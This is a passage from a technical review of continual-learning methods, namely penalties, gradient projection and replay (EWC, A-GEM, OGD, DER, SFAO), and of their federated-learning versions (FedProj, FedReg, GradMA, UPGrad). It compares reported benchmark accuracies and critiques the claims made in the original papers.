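| A-GEM | 89.1% | 0.06 | 477 s | 62.3% | 0.07 | 449 s |
| Joint training | 95.3% | – | – | 68.3% | – | – |

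On permuted MNIST, EWC helped, but another penalty method, RWalk from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, helped much more. RWalk reached 85.7% accuracy with forgetting of 0.08, which is close to A-GEM. On split CIFAR-100, EWC did no better than no protection, and RWalk lost its advantage, with 40.9% accuracy.

A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM and much cheaper. The paper describes it as about 100 times faster, but its own timings give a factor of 7 on permuted MNIST and 12 on split CIFAR-100. During training, GEM holds one gradient per task, so with 20 tasks it needs about 20 numbers per weight, compared with four for EWC and two for A-GEM. (GEM and A-GEM also need room for the network's activations on the stored examples.)

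### OGD, A-GEM and EWC after five passes

Farajtabar and colleagues gave each method five passes over each of five tasks. OGD stored 200 gradients and A-GEM stored 200 examples. On permuted MNIST, the final accuracy on the first task was 85.5% for A-GEM, 79.5% for OGD, 64.5% for EWC and 60.6% for plain training. Averaging their results over all five tasks gives:

| Benchmark | No protection | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | Joint training |
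|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 79.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Rotated MNIST, 0 to 40 degrees | 83.4% | 83.5% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Split MNIST | 94.3% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

OGD and A-GEM performed about equally well on the first two benchmarks. On split MNIST, OGD nearly matched joint training, while A-GEM did no better than plain training. This is consistent with the argument for protecting outputs, because telling two digits apart is easy, and the loss gradients A-GEM relies on shrink once the network fits almost every example.

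These tests used fairly similar tasks. Farajtabar and colleagues found that every method, including OGD, failed badly when tasks differed more, for example when the digits in the second task were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

### Conditions that disadvantaged EWC

GEM and A-GEM use old examples at every update, while EWC uses old data only to estimate how important each parameter is. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also list an episodic memory among EWC's components, but EWC's penalty cannot use it to correct later updates. These experiments therefore compare methods that differ in their access to old data as well as in how they prevent forgetting.

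Training for a single pass also hurts EWC. Its derivation assumes that the network has reached a minimum of the old loss, and one pass over the 2,500 images in a split CIFAR-100 task is unlikely to reach one. Chaudhry and colleagues suspected that this was part of the problem, along with the size of the network, since a larger network has more spare capacity for keeping tasks apart. To test both ideas, they trained small and large networks for up to 10 passes on permuted MNIST and up to 30 on split CIFAR-100. The small and large networks had hidden layers of 256 and 2,000 units for MNIST, and were a reduced and a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

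More passes substantially improved EWC's accuracy only in the large networks. That may explain why five passes improved it so little in the OGD experiments, where the hidden layers had 100 units. Heckel used a network with more than four times as many weights, and there EWC came close to joint training on permuted MNIST.

Chaudhry and colleagues add that penalties look better after many passes over the data partly because plain training then does much worse. A penalty can therefore improve greatly on plain training and still give mediocre accuracy.

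Tuning on only three tasks may also handicap the penalty methods. A penalty strength that suits three tasks can be wrong for 17, because the penalties accumulate. One penalty method, synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance during training instead of at the end of each task, failed to train at all on permuted MNIST with settings chosen this way. A-GEM avoids the problem because it has no penalty strength to choose. The test would be unfair if a user could tune the penalty on the full sequence. But the later tasks usually haven't arrived when the user has to choose the penalty, and in that case avoiding the choice is a real advantage of projection.

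### Why not train on the stored examples?

GEM and A-GEM need stored examples, but one could instead train on those examples directly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this because they feared overfitting.

An A-GEM step, g + λg_ref, is already a replay step with a computed weight. Ordinary replay with equal-sized batches of old and new examples follows the average of the two gradients, which points in the same direction as g + g_ref, so its weight is always 1. If φ is the angle between g and g_ref, A-GEM's weight is:

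λ = −cos φ × ‖g‖ / ‖g_ref‖ if φ is more than 90 degrees, and 0 otherwise

If the two gradients are equally long, λ is 0 for angles up to 90 degrees, 0.5 at 120 degrees, and 1 only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Replay therefore almost always gives the old loss more weight. A-GEM gives it more weight only when g_ref is much shorter than g, which can happen just after a new task begins, when the network still fits the old examples well. If g_ref is a tenth as long as g, λ at 120 degrees is 5.

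Over a whole training run, A-GEM is designed to stop the loss on old tasks from rising, while replay keeps training the network to lower it. This difference matters if the network hasn't finished learning the old tasks, as is likely after one pass through the data. In the A-GEM experiments on split CIFAR-100, the final network correctly classified only 72.1% of the stored examples and 62.3% of the test images. It had underfit the memory, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had wanted to avoid overfitting it.

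*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019), written by a group that included all four A-GEM authors, compared plain replay with A-GEM, EWC and unprotected training. Using the same single-pass protocol on four image benchmarks, the group found that replay beat all three, even with very few stored examples. On split CIFAR-100, replay led A-GEM by 1.7 percentage points with one stored example per class and by more than 5 points with 13. It led EWC and unprotected training by about 15 points with one example per class and about 28 with 13.

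Replay trains on the same few examples repeatedly, yet it doesn't overfit them badly. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that training on later tasks acts as a regulariser for the earlier ones. The new data keeps moving the weights, which makes it harder for the network to settle on a solution that works only for the stored examples.

The choice of examples matters most when the memory is tiny. Random selection from the whole stream can leave some early classes with no examples. With an average of one example per class on split CIFAR-100, random selection scored 3.5 points below a method that kept every class represented. With three or more per class, random selection worked best.

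A-GEM may have done worse in this test because every method drew just 10 stored examples per update, whereas the original A-GEM experiments on split CIFAR-100 allowed up to 1,300. A reference gradient from 10 examples is noisy, and A-GEM uses it both to detect conflicts and to correct them. Replay uses noisy gradients too, but they only have to be right on average.

### Fixed, computed and loss-balanced weights

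A better-controlled comparison comes from *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, which used 128 to 256 stored examples per reference gradient. The paper writes GEM, A-GEM and replay as versions of one update:

α₁g + α₂g_ref

A-GEM fixes α₁ at 1 and computes α₂ from the angle and lengths of the gradients. It never looks at the losses themselves, so it gives the new task full weight even when the network has nearly mastered it and is failing on the old ones. The paper's first alternative, MEGA-I, uses the losses instead:

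- While the new loss is above a small threshold, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = L_old / L_new.
- Once the new loss is at or below the threshold, α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, so the network trains only on stored examples.

For example, if the old loss is 0.8 and the new loss is 0.4, the old gradient gets a weight of 2, whether or not the gradients conflict. A second version, MEGA-II, rotates the new gradient towards the old one by an angle that depends on the two losses, without changing its length.

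The paper also tested MEGA-I with both weights fixed at 1, which is plain replay. Split CUB contains photographs of birds and split AWA photographs of other animals:

| Benchmark | A-GEM | Both weights fixed at 1 | MEGA-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 89.3% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 64.7% | 66.1% |
| Split CUB | 61.8% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Split AWA | 45.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% |

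Plain replay beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks, and MEGA-I kept most of its advantage without loss balancing. On split CUB, it kept 17.6 of the 17.9 points with the loss weights fixed at 1. Results on split AWA varied by about five points between runs, so the small gain from loss balancing there could be noise. Most of the improvement over A-GEM seems to come from training on the stored examples at every step, including steps where the gradients agree.

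### When the network doesn't know the task

In most of the experiments so far on split datasets, the network was told which task each test image came from and made few passes over the data. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) changed both conditions in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. They argue that training for a single pass makes forgetting hard to distinguish from underfitting, because you can't measure how much of a task a method preserves if the network never learned it well. They therefore trained a full ResNet-18 for 50 passes per task on split CIFAR-10 and 100 on split Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

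Simple replay consistently beat more elaborate methods under these conditions. GEM and A-GEM had looked better than replay in some single-pass studies, but they did not consistently do so here. Buzzega and colleagues also found gradient-based methods like these less effective on permuted and rotated MNIST, where the network had to recognise digits without being given the permutation or rotation used.

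A-GEM's constraint is a poor fit when the network must choose among all the classes, because training on new classes raises their scores for every image, including images of old classes. The old loss can jump in the first few updates, before the reference gradient has grown large enough to prevent it. After that, A-GEM is designed to keep the old loss from rising further, but not to bring it back down. Replay does bring it down, because it trains the network to rank old and new classes against each other.

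The large network and many passes over the data should have suited EWC, but Buzzega and colleagues describe the gap between their method and two penalty methods, SI and a version of EWC with a running importance estimate, as apparently "unbridgeable". They suggest that importance estimates from early tasks become unreliable later on.

Their method, dark experience replay (DER), stores the network's logits z along with each example x. If f(x) is the vector of logits the network gives now, DER minimises:

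L_new + α × mean of ‖z − f(x)‖² over stored examples

DER++ adds the ordinary loss on the stored labels to DER. Like OGD, both methods are meant to keep old outputs the same, but they measure the change in outputs directly at the current weights, while OGD uses gradients that go out of date.

### Selective gradient projection

Recent projection research has focused on reducing memory use and avoiding unnecessary projection. In March 2026, Singh and colleagues published a method called SFAO, which determines separately for each layer whether to project the gradient. It compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and finds the highest cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions). If this is above an upper threshold, SFAO uses the gradient unchanged. If it is between the upper and lower thresholds, SFAO projects the gradient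 as OGD does, and if it is below the lower threshold, SFAO skips the update.

SFAO's rule checks the *highest* sampled cosine, so it can accept an update that conflicts with a stored gradient. The paper says that accepted updates are safe because even the worst sampled cosine is non-negative, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose the new gradient is (−1, 3) and the stored gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The cosines are about 0.95 and −0.32. With a threshold of 0.9, SFAO accepts the update unchanged, despite its negative cosine with the second stored gradient.

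Averaging the paper's accuracies over tasks gives the following results. All methods used a small fully connected network for MNIST and a large image network, Wide ResNet, for the rest:

| Benchmark | No protection | EWC | SI | OGD | SFAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 75.7% | 33.6% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.5% |
| Permuted MNIST, 3 tasks | 80.3% | 75.3% | 94.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
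| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 65.6% | 21.1% | 65.7% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 13.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Split Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 17.6% | 22.1% | 18.0% | 20.9% | 26.3% |

SI, a penalty method, clearly did best on both MNIST benchmarks and on split CIFAR-100. The projection methods OGD and SFAO did best on split CIFAR-10, and SFAO did best on Tiny ImageNet. Neither projection method beat plain training on permuted MNIST.

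These rankings deserve little weight, because some of the baselines look broken. EWC with a penalty strength of zero is plain training, so a well-tuned EWC should do about as well as plain training or better, yet it scored 33.6% against 75.7%. OGD averaged 68.0% on split MNIST, compared with 98.8% in the original OGD experiments. The settings differed, since Singh and colleagues trained for two passes with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), but the gap is still surprising. They also tried several thresholds for SFAO and reported the best result.

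The memory savings are more convincing. SFAO keeps at most 200 gradients, and on five permuted MNIST tasks it used 155 megabytes, compared with 7,278 for OGD. On split CIFAR-100, where OGD also had a storage cap, SFAO used slightly more memory than OGD.

SFAO's comparison includes no replay method, which is common for projection methods that store no old examples. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), which measures distance between gradients with the Fisher information matrix, also leaves out replay because it is meant for settings where old data can't be used. That is reasonable for a hospital that has to delete its records, but someone who can store old examples can't use these results to decide whether to choose projection over replay.

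### Where the ranking stands in 2026

Penalties look better than they did in the early tests, largely because researchers have repaired EWC. Liu and Chang tested their logit-reversal version of EWC on CIFAR-100, with classes arriving over time and no information about the task. In their 10-step test, ordinary EWC reached 27.0% and the repaired version 60.9%. iCaRL, a 2017 replay method that classifies each image by comparing it with stored examples of each class, reached 54.2% with the better of its two classifiers. Liu and Chang don't present their method as the state of the art, but much of EWC's poor record on this kind of test may come from how it estimates importance.

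*Layers Matter* (2026) compared replay with EWC on split CIFAR-100, with 500, 2,000 or 6,200 stored examples. Replay beat EWC at every memory size on two larger networks, both ResNets, but EWC won at every size on a small convolutional network. The small-network result counts against the idea that EWC needs a large network, though a large network may help replay even more than it helps EWC. Adding replay of 500 examples to EWC raised its score from 55.5% to 59.3% on one ResNet and from 45.3% to 50.5% on the other.

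Replay from a small memory does not prevent forgetting when the network isn't given the task. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) tested DER++, a replay method, with 200 stored examples. Its accuracy on split CIFAR-10 was 95.4% with the task given and 62.3% without, and on split Tiny ImageNet it was 39.0% and 10.5%. The paper also found that ordinary penalty methods fail without task information, even when a pre-trained network supplies good features.

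Replay is therefore the standard for comparison when old examples can be kept, and GEM and A-GEM usually don't outperform it. The case for projection is stronger when old examples aren't available and the network is given the task's identity. GPM forgot less than replay with a similar memory budget in Saha and colleagues' tests, though it did much worse when it had to distinguish digits learned at different times. The ranking of GPM, repaired EWC and newer forms of replay is less certain. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes repeated warnings in large surveys that gains depend on the order of tasks, the size of the memory, and whether the optimiser's running averages carry over from one task to the next.

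### Using projection and replay together

Replay and projection can work together, but *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (2024) shows that replay is largely incompatible with methods like GPM. GPM removes the part of each layer's gradient that lies along old inputs, which is where the gradients of replayed examples lie. If GPM's basis describes those inputs well, projecting the combined gradient of new and replayed examples removes almost everything the network would have learned from the replayed ones.

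GEM's inequality doesn't have this problem, because it allows the old loss to fall. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* proposes combining replay, which defines the loss to optimise, with projection, which changes how that loss is optimised. The method computes the gradient of the combined loss on new and stored examples, then applies the GEM or A-GEM projection to it.

With A-GEM's projection, and the same stored examples for both purposes, the result has a simple form. The replay gradient g + g_ref conflicts with g_ref only if A-GEM's λ would be greater than 1. In that case, the projection adds just enough of g_ref to remove the conflict, and the update is:

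g + max(1, λ) g_ref

On most steps this is ordinary replay, which keeps lowering the old loss even when the gradients agree. Projection applies when replay's fixed weight is too small to stop the old loss from rising, which can happen in the first updates on a new task.

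## Federated training on one task: keeping clients from forgetting the shared model

Even when all clients work on the same task, local training on one client makes the shared model worse at classes missing from that client's data. The model learned those classes from other clients' data, which this client can't see. A federated version of GEM or A-GEM therefore needs a substitute for the old examples that these methods store.

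Three methods find one in different places:

- FedProj, from Chunduru and colleagues, measures how far a client's outputs move on a public dataset.
- FedReg, from Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training*, alters the client's own examples until the shared model mistakes them for something else.
- GradMA, from Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GradMA*, uses the client's own gradients and its distance from the shared model, and makes a further correction at the server.

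### FedProj: a memory made of public data

FedProj assumes that the server and the clients share a public dataset, which needs no labels and can show quite different things from the private data. For CIFAR-10, the public images came from CIFAR-100. A round goes like this:

1. Each sampled client receives the shared model, together with the logits that the previous round's clients gave, on average, for a set of public examples.
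2. At every local step, the client computes the gradient g on its private data and a reference gradient g_ref on the public examples.
3. If the two conflict, the client projects g with the formula derived earlier.
4. The server averages the clients' weights. It then trains the averaged model to reproduce the clients' average outputs on the public data, which is called distillation. An optional penalty limits how far the weights move during this stage.

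The reference gradient is the gradient of a memory loss. For one public example, let q_j be the probability of class j according to the averaged logits, and p_j the probability from the client's current model. The memory loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, averaged over the public examples:

L_mem = mean of Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

This loss is zero when the client's probabilities match the averaged ones and positive otherwise. If the averaged probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the client drifts to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the loss on that example is about 0.17.

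(The pseudocode computes the reference gradient from labels on the public data instead. That can't be how the CIFAR-10 experiments worked, since CIFAR-100's labels don't correspond to the ten classes.)

Chunduru and colleagues first tried the idea on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. They reduced each flower to two numbers so that they could draw the boundaries between species, and gave three clients different mixtures of species. After local training, each client's boundaries fitted its own flowers but did not fit the rest. The global model reached 64% accuracy with federated averaging and 93.33% with FedProj. The drawings show forgetting clearly, but such a small experiment provides little evidence of how much the method helps a large network.

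### FedProj's results on images and text

The main image tests used 100 clients (50 for CIFAR-100), of which 10% took part in each round and trained for 20 local passes. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. FedDF is a rival that also distils the clients' models on public data, but doesn't project gradients. These are the accuracies with Dirichlet α = 0.3, with the standard deviation over three runs:

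| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.19% ± 1.48 | 33.72% ± 0.17 | 40.59% ± 0.12 |
| FedProx | 61.40% ± 0.92 | 33.96% ± 0.88 | 40.69% ± 0.07 |
| FedDF | 61.32% ± 2.02 | 33.65% ± 0.65 | 39.34% ± 0.37 |
| FedProj | 65.52% ± 0.86 | 35.27% ± 0.11 | 41.46% ± 0.55 |

With the milder skew of α = 0.5, FedProj beat FedAvg by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.9 points on each of the other two datasets. In each test, it beat the best of eight competing methods by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

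These leads depend on the strength of the server's weight penalty. The paper lists FedProj's accuracy at four strengths, including zero, and the main results match the best of the four in every test. At the other three strengths, FedProj scored below FedAvg in 8 of 18 cases, including all three on CINIC-10 with α = 0.3. Changing the strength shifts accuracy by about as much as FedProj's lead over FedAvg, though Chunduru and colleagues call the penalty's benefit marginal.

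FedProj also uses public data, which FedAvg and FedProx don't. Public data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because FedDF, which also uses it, scored below FedAvg in five of the six image tests. The best evidence in the paper that projection itself contributes comes from an experiment in which clients skipped the projection at random and kept the rest of FedProj. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3, accuracy rose sharply with the share of updates that clients projected. With α = 0.5, skipping a moderate share of projections had little effect, but accuracy fell steeply when clients skipped most of them.

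The gains on text look larger. Fifteen clients fine-tuned a small language model, with 30% of them taking part in each of 15 rounds. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, and MARC contains product reviews:

| Task | Skew | FedAvg | FedDF | FedProj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | α = 0.3 | 35.67% ± 1.21 | 36.65% ± 1.32 | 44.38% ± 3.91 |
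| MNLI | α = 0.5 | 41.91% ± 3.98 | 41.07% ± 5.88 | 45.13% ± 3.10 |
| SST-2 | α = 0.3 | 56.96% ± 1.36 | 51.43% ± 2.19 | 64.80% ± 5.1 |
| SST-2 | α = 0.5 | 55.08% ± 6.46 | 54.45% ± 3.86 | 65.98% ± 2.87 |
| MARC | α = 0.3 | 37.21% ± 2.85 | 40.74% ± 2.91 | 45.15% ± 1.59 |
| MARC | α = 0.5 | 40.86% ± 2.89 | 38.40% ± 6.05 | 46.52% ± 4.42 |

Random guessing would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on SST-2, so the FedAvg models had barely learned either task. FedProj's advantage may therefore come more from helping models start learning than from helping them remember. The public text was also similar to the private text. For MNLI, it came from SNLI, another dataset for the same task.

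Chunduru and colleagues evaluate their method for preventing forgetting mainly by final accuracy, which could also rise because clients learn their own data better. Measuring forgetting itself would help. Lee and colleagues had already used a class-by-class version of the forgetting measure in federated learning in 2021, and *Flashback* proposes another that counts only the drops in class accuracy from one round to the next. Chunduru and colleagues also don't compare their method with a version of EWC, although FedCurv had existed since 2019.

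### Does projection guarantee that global knowledge survives?

The FedProj paper concludes that its formula "guarantees that local model updates do not negatively affect global knowledge retention". The derivation supports only the claim that, to first order, a small enough plain gradient step won't raise the memory loss beyond the small violation that ε allows.

The memory loss is only a proxy for the loss on the other clients' data. A client could keep its outputs on CIFAR-100 images unchanged and still get worse at recognising the classes it lacks. As with A-GEM, the constraint applies only to an average over the public examples, so the outputs on some of them can get worse. The averaged outputs may also be wrong, in which case the constraint preserves their errors.

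The experiments also used Adam, which can undo the projection. The guarantee covers each client separately, but the server then averages the clients' weights, and averaging several networks with low memory loss can produce a network with higher memory loss.

### The start of a round

The protection is weakest when local training begins. For one public example, the gradient of the memory loss is:

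∇L_mem = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ∇f_j

where f_j is the client's logit for class j. The server has just trained the shared model to reproduce the averaged outputs, so p_j is close to q_j for every class, and the reference gradient is close to zero. It isn't exactly zero, because distillation lasts only one to three passes and doesn't match the outputs perfectly. But a short reference gradient gives an unreliable direction, and the constant ε shrinks the correction further.

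The two-weight example from the comparison with EWC shows the size of the effect if we use its old loss, ½(10x² + 0.1y²), in place of the memory loss. The unprotected first step, to (0.1, 0.1), raises the loss from 0 to 0.0505. After the projected second step, the loss is about 0.051.

That is only 1% of the 5.05 it would reach with no protection, so one free step does little harm. But each client can take such a step in every round.

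### FedReg: a memory made from the client's own data

FedReg doesn't need public data. Each client takes one of its own images and makes ten small, successive changes to its pixels, each in the direction that raises the shared model's loss on the true label. It then labels the result with the shared model's prediction. Xu and colleagues call these examples pseudo-data. If a client has only images of the digit 3, the shared model might classify some altered images as 8s, and the client then has to preserve those predictions. This gives the client some information about a class it doesn't hold.

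Pseudo-data can contradict the client's real data, since an altered 3 may still look like a 3. FedReg therefore also makes *perturbed data*, which keeps the true labels. The changes are a hundredth of the size, and FedReg requires that the loss on these examples not rise.

The shared model's loss on the pseudo-data is at its minimum when the round begins, because the labels are its own predictions. This is the same problem that FedProj has, but FedReg corrects the client's total movement since the start of the round instead of its latest step. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, θ the client's current weights, and g_mid the gradient of the pseudo-data loss halfway between them. To a good approximation, the pseudo-data loss has changed by:

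⟨θ − θ₀, g_mid⟩

The halfway point makes the second-order errors cancel, so the expression is exact for a quadratic loss. If it is positive, the loss has risen, and FedReg replaces θ with:

θ − (⟨θ − θ₀, g_mid⟩ / ‖g_mid‖²) g_mid

It then makes the same kind of correction for the perturbed data.

In the two-weight example, the client is at (0.1, 0.1) after its first step, and the gradient at the halfway point (0.05, 0.05) is (0.5, 0.005). The correction moves the client to about (−0.001, 0.099), and the loss falls from 0.0505 to 0.0005. The client keeps nearly all of its movement along y, which was almost harmless, and loses its movement along x. The rule can also be too strict, since if the loss curved equally in every direction, the correction would return the client to where it started.

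Xu and colleagues compared FedReg with FedProx, with the EWC-based FedCurv of Shoham and colleagues, and with SCAFFOLD. SCAFFOLD estimates how each client's gradient usually differs from the average over all clients, and corrects every local step for the difference. Most of the splits were extreme. In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, 10,000 clients held five images each, all of one class. In the CIFAR-100 tests, each of 50,000 clients held a single image. The table gives final accuracy:

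| Test | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedCurv | FedReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class per client | 97.6% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, five random images | 57.6% | 57.6% | 44.7% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one class per client | 37.1% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 36.8% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 32.3% | 32.5% | – | 31.6% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained network | 88.3% | 88.0% | – | 88.2% | 89.8% |
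| Lung scans for COVID-19 | 61.4% | 62.0% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

FedReg's gains are far larger than FedProj's on the CIFAR tests with models trained from scratch, but small where every method does well. FedReg was also faster on handwritten digits. On EMNIST, with one class per client, it took 24 rounds to come within 10% of the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent, compared with 170 for FedAvg and 178 for FedProx.

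One baseline suggests that local training lowers accuracy. On one-class CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.9% when each client took a single step per round, compared with 37.1% for FedAvg. Several local steps therefore did worse than one, unless the clients used FedReg. Xu and colleagues also measured forgetting directly, as the rise in loss on data from the previous round's clients, and found that it was significantly smaller with FedReg than with FedAvg.

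I doubt that reduced forgetting explains the whole gain. A client with five images overfits easily, and training on slightly perturbed copies with correct labels is known to make a network more robust. FedReg might therefore improve accuracy partly by giving each client more varied data. The 14-point lead with randomly assigned images fits either explanation, because a client with five images still lacks at least half of the ten classes.

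### Projecting against distance from the shared model

A client could avoid both public data and pseudo-data by using FedProx's proximal term as its memory loss. The reference gradient is then θ − θ₀, the client's displacement from the shared model.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *FedSOL*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1. They used each memory loss in two ways, as a penalty added to the client's loss and as the reference for projection. Besides squared distance, they tried the KL divergence from the shared model's outputs on the client's own images. Plain FedAvg scored 56.13% ± 0.78:

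| Memory loss | As a penalty | As a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 59.80% ± 1.12 | 56.35% ± 2.85 |
| KL divergence on the client's data | 60.31% ± 2.07 | 50.88% ± 3.55 |

Both penalties helped, but projection gave no benefit with squared distance and did serious harm with KL divergence. This is the most direct comparison of penalties and projection here, because both use the same memory loss within each row.

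The geometry explains the result for squared distance. Suppose the client's gradient points the same way for several steps. Projection leaves the first step unchanged, because the displacement is zero. Any further movement in that direction increases the distance, so projection removes it completely and the client stops after one step. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, so the client can still move perpendicular to its displacement. A penalty lets the client keep moving in the same direction until the penalty's pull balances the gradient.

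With KL divergence, the constraint applies to the same images the client is trying to learn. If the shared model gets one of them wrong, correcting the mistake means moving away from the shared model's output, which projection prevents. FedProj uses the same kind of loss on different images, which probably leaves the client much more room to learn. The choice of reference data may determine whether projection helps.

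Lee and colleagues gave up direct projection. Their method, FedSOL, temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that raises the proximal loss fastest, computes the client's gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They show that, under some assumptions, this reduces the conflict between the client's loss and the proximal loss without removing part of the gradient.

### GradMA's corrections at the client and the server

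GradMA's client also projects against displacement, and adds two more constraints. At each local step, a small quadratic program finds the closest vector to the gradient that doesn't conflict with any of these:

- the client's gradient at its previous step;
- the gradient of the client's own loss at the shared weights;
- the displacement θ − θ₀.

Luo and colleagues point out that when only the displacement constraint is active, the result is a FedProx step whose strength the program sets. The three vectors contain information about other clients' data only through the shared weights.

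The constraints can also be very tight. If the client's first step follows its gradient g unchanged, the displacement afterwards is −ηg. The second step must then have a nonnegative inner product with both g and −ηg, which is possible only if it is perpendicular to g, so with exact gradients the client can't continue in its initial direction.

GradMA's server corrects for a different cause of forgetting. When only 10 of 100 clients take part in a round, the average contains nothing from the other 90. The server therefore keeps a running sum of each client's past updates, giving older updates less and less weight. It combines the new average with momentum from earlier rounds, then uses a second quadratic program to find the closest direction that conflicts with none of the stored sums. To save memory, it can discard the sums for the clients that take part least often.

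Luo and colleagues tested each correction separately. On CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients per round and five local steps, the top test accuracies were:

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.5% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| FedProx | 71.6% | 48.6% | 20.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | 53.3% | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 71.0% | 51.9% | 21.0% |
| GradMA, client only | 72.3% | 50.3% | 19.0% |
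| GradMA, server only | 78.8% | 64.6% | 28.4% |
| GradMA, both | 79.9% | 65.9% | 30.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the server. The client's correction changed accuracy by two or three points, which is within the variation between runs. It helped much more on MNIST with α = 0.01 (63.3%, against 46.2% for FedAvg). The full method's lead shrinks as more clients take part. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, it led FedAvg by 3.5 points with five clients per round and by 0.9 with 50. This fits the idea that the server's memory makes up for absent clients.

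On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, the gain from GradMA's server seems to come more from accumulating old updates than from projection. MIFA, another method in the comparison, stores each client's latest update and averages them all, and it scored 50.6%. GradMA's server scored between 53% and 55% when it also stored only the latest updates, and between 60% and 67% when it accumulated older ones. On MNIST, however, accumulation made little difference.

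### Controlled tests of projection at the server

Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, 2026) isolated the effect of projection at the server. They used UPGrad, which projects each client's update so that it conflicts with no other client's, then averages the results. They rescaled the average to the length of FedAvg's update, so only its direction differed. Without rescaling, UPGrad's update was up to three times as long as FedAvg's, which acts like a larger learning rate.

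With 20 clients and α = 0.5, UPGrad raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.7% to 57.5% and did better in 14 of 15 paired runs. The gain disappeared when only half the clients took part in each round. UPGrad also had no detectable gain in the test with the most conflict, where each of five clients held two classes that no other client had.

Even the 0.8-point gain may have little to do with conflict between clients. UPGrad tends to give small clients more influence than FedAvg does. Weighting all clients equally produced a similar gain, while rotating the update by the same angle in a random direction did not.

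In these experiments, UPGrad's guarantee applies to the client updates that the server projects, not to the clients' true gradients. The two differ because each client trains for a full local pass before sending its update. The typical cosine between a client's update and its true gradient at the shared weights fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the sixtieth. UPGrad's direction never conflicted with the updates it received, but it conflicted with at least one client's true gradient in 44 of 90 checks. In the sixtieth round, it still conflicted with fewer clients than the plain average did, 3.5 out of 20 compared with 9.8.

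Other recent methods use different reference directions. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) derives a closed-form server update that stays as close as possible to a reference direction while agreeing with every client, and applies it separately to each layer. The paper reports higher accuracy and smaller differences between clients. In *PSL-RGHA* (2026), which splits the network between clients and server, the server combines the clients' gradients into one reference direction and broadcasts it so that the gradients can be aligned with it. Both methods can use information from other clients without public data, but only what those clients have sent.

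### How strong are FedProx and SCAFFOLD as rivals?

FedProx is often no harder to beat than FedAvg. In the FedReg and GradMA experiments, the two were usually within a point of each other. *FedOAED* (2025) reports a similarly small gap on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 75.36% for FedProx and 75.28% for FedAvg at α = 0.5. On one skewed split of CIFAR-10, though, FedProx reached 45.59% and FedAvg 42.35%. FedProx also did better in *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of medical data, where it was the best of six algorithms in 7 of 16 settings, mostly non-IID ones.

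SCAFFOLD's results depend heavily on the setting. It did badly in both the FedReg and GradMA experiments, and in *FedOAED* it stalled near 20% on a text dataset where FedProx reached about 45%. Xu and colleagues explain that its corrections depend on each client's history, so they become inaccurate when thousands of clients each take part only rarely. In *Med-MMFL*, however, SCAFFOLD was consistently among the top algorithms, and strongest on IID data. A method that beats SCAFFOLD by a wide margin on thousands of phones may therefore not do so on a few hospitals that take part in every round.

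FedProj, FedReg and GradMA can't be ranked by the size of their gains either. Chunduru and colleagues didn't compare FedProj with the other two, and Luo and colleagues didn't compare GradMA with FedReg, which they describe as needing generated pseudo-data. FedProj's tests also used much milder skew than the hardest FedReg and GradMA tests, so there was probably less forgetting to prevent.

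## Federated training on a sequence of tasks

When tasks change over time, federated training has to protect what the network learned from earlier tasks, even though clients may have deleted their old examples and the server never had any. Either the clients and the server work out what to protect before clients delete the old data, or each client keeps a few old examples.

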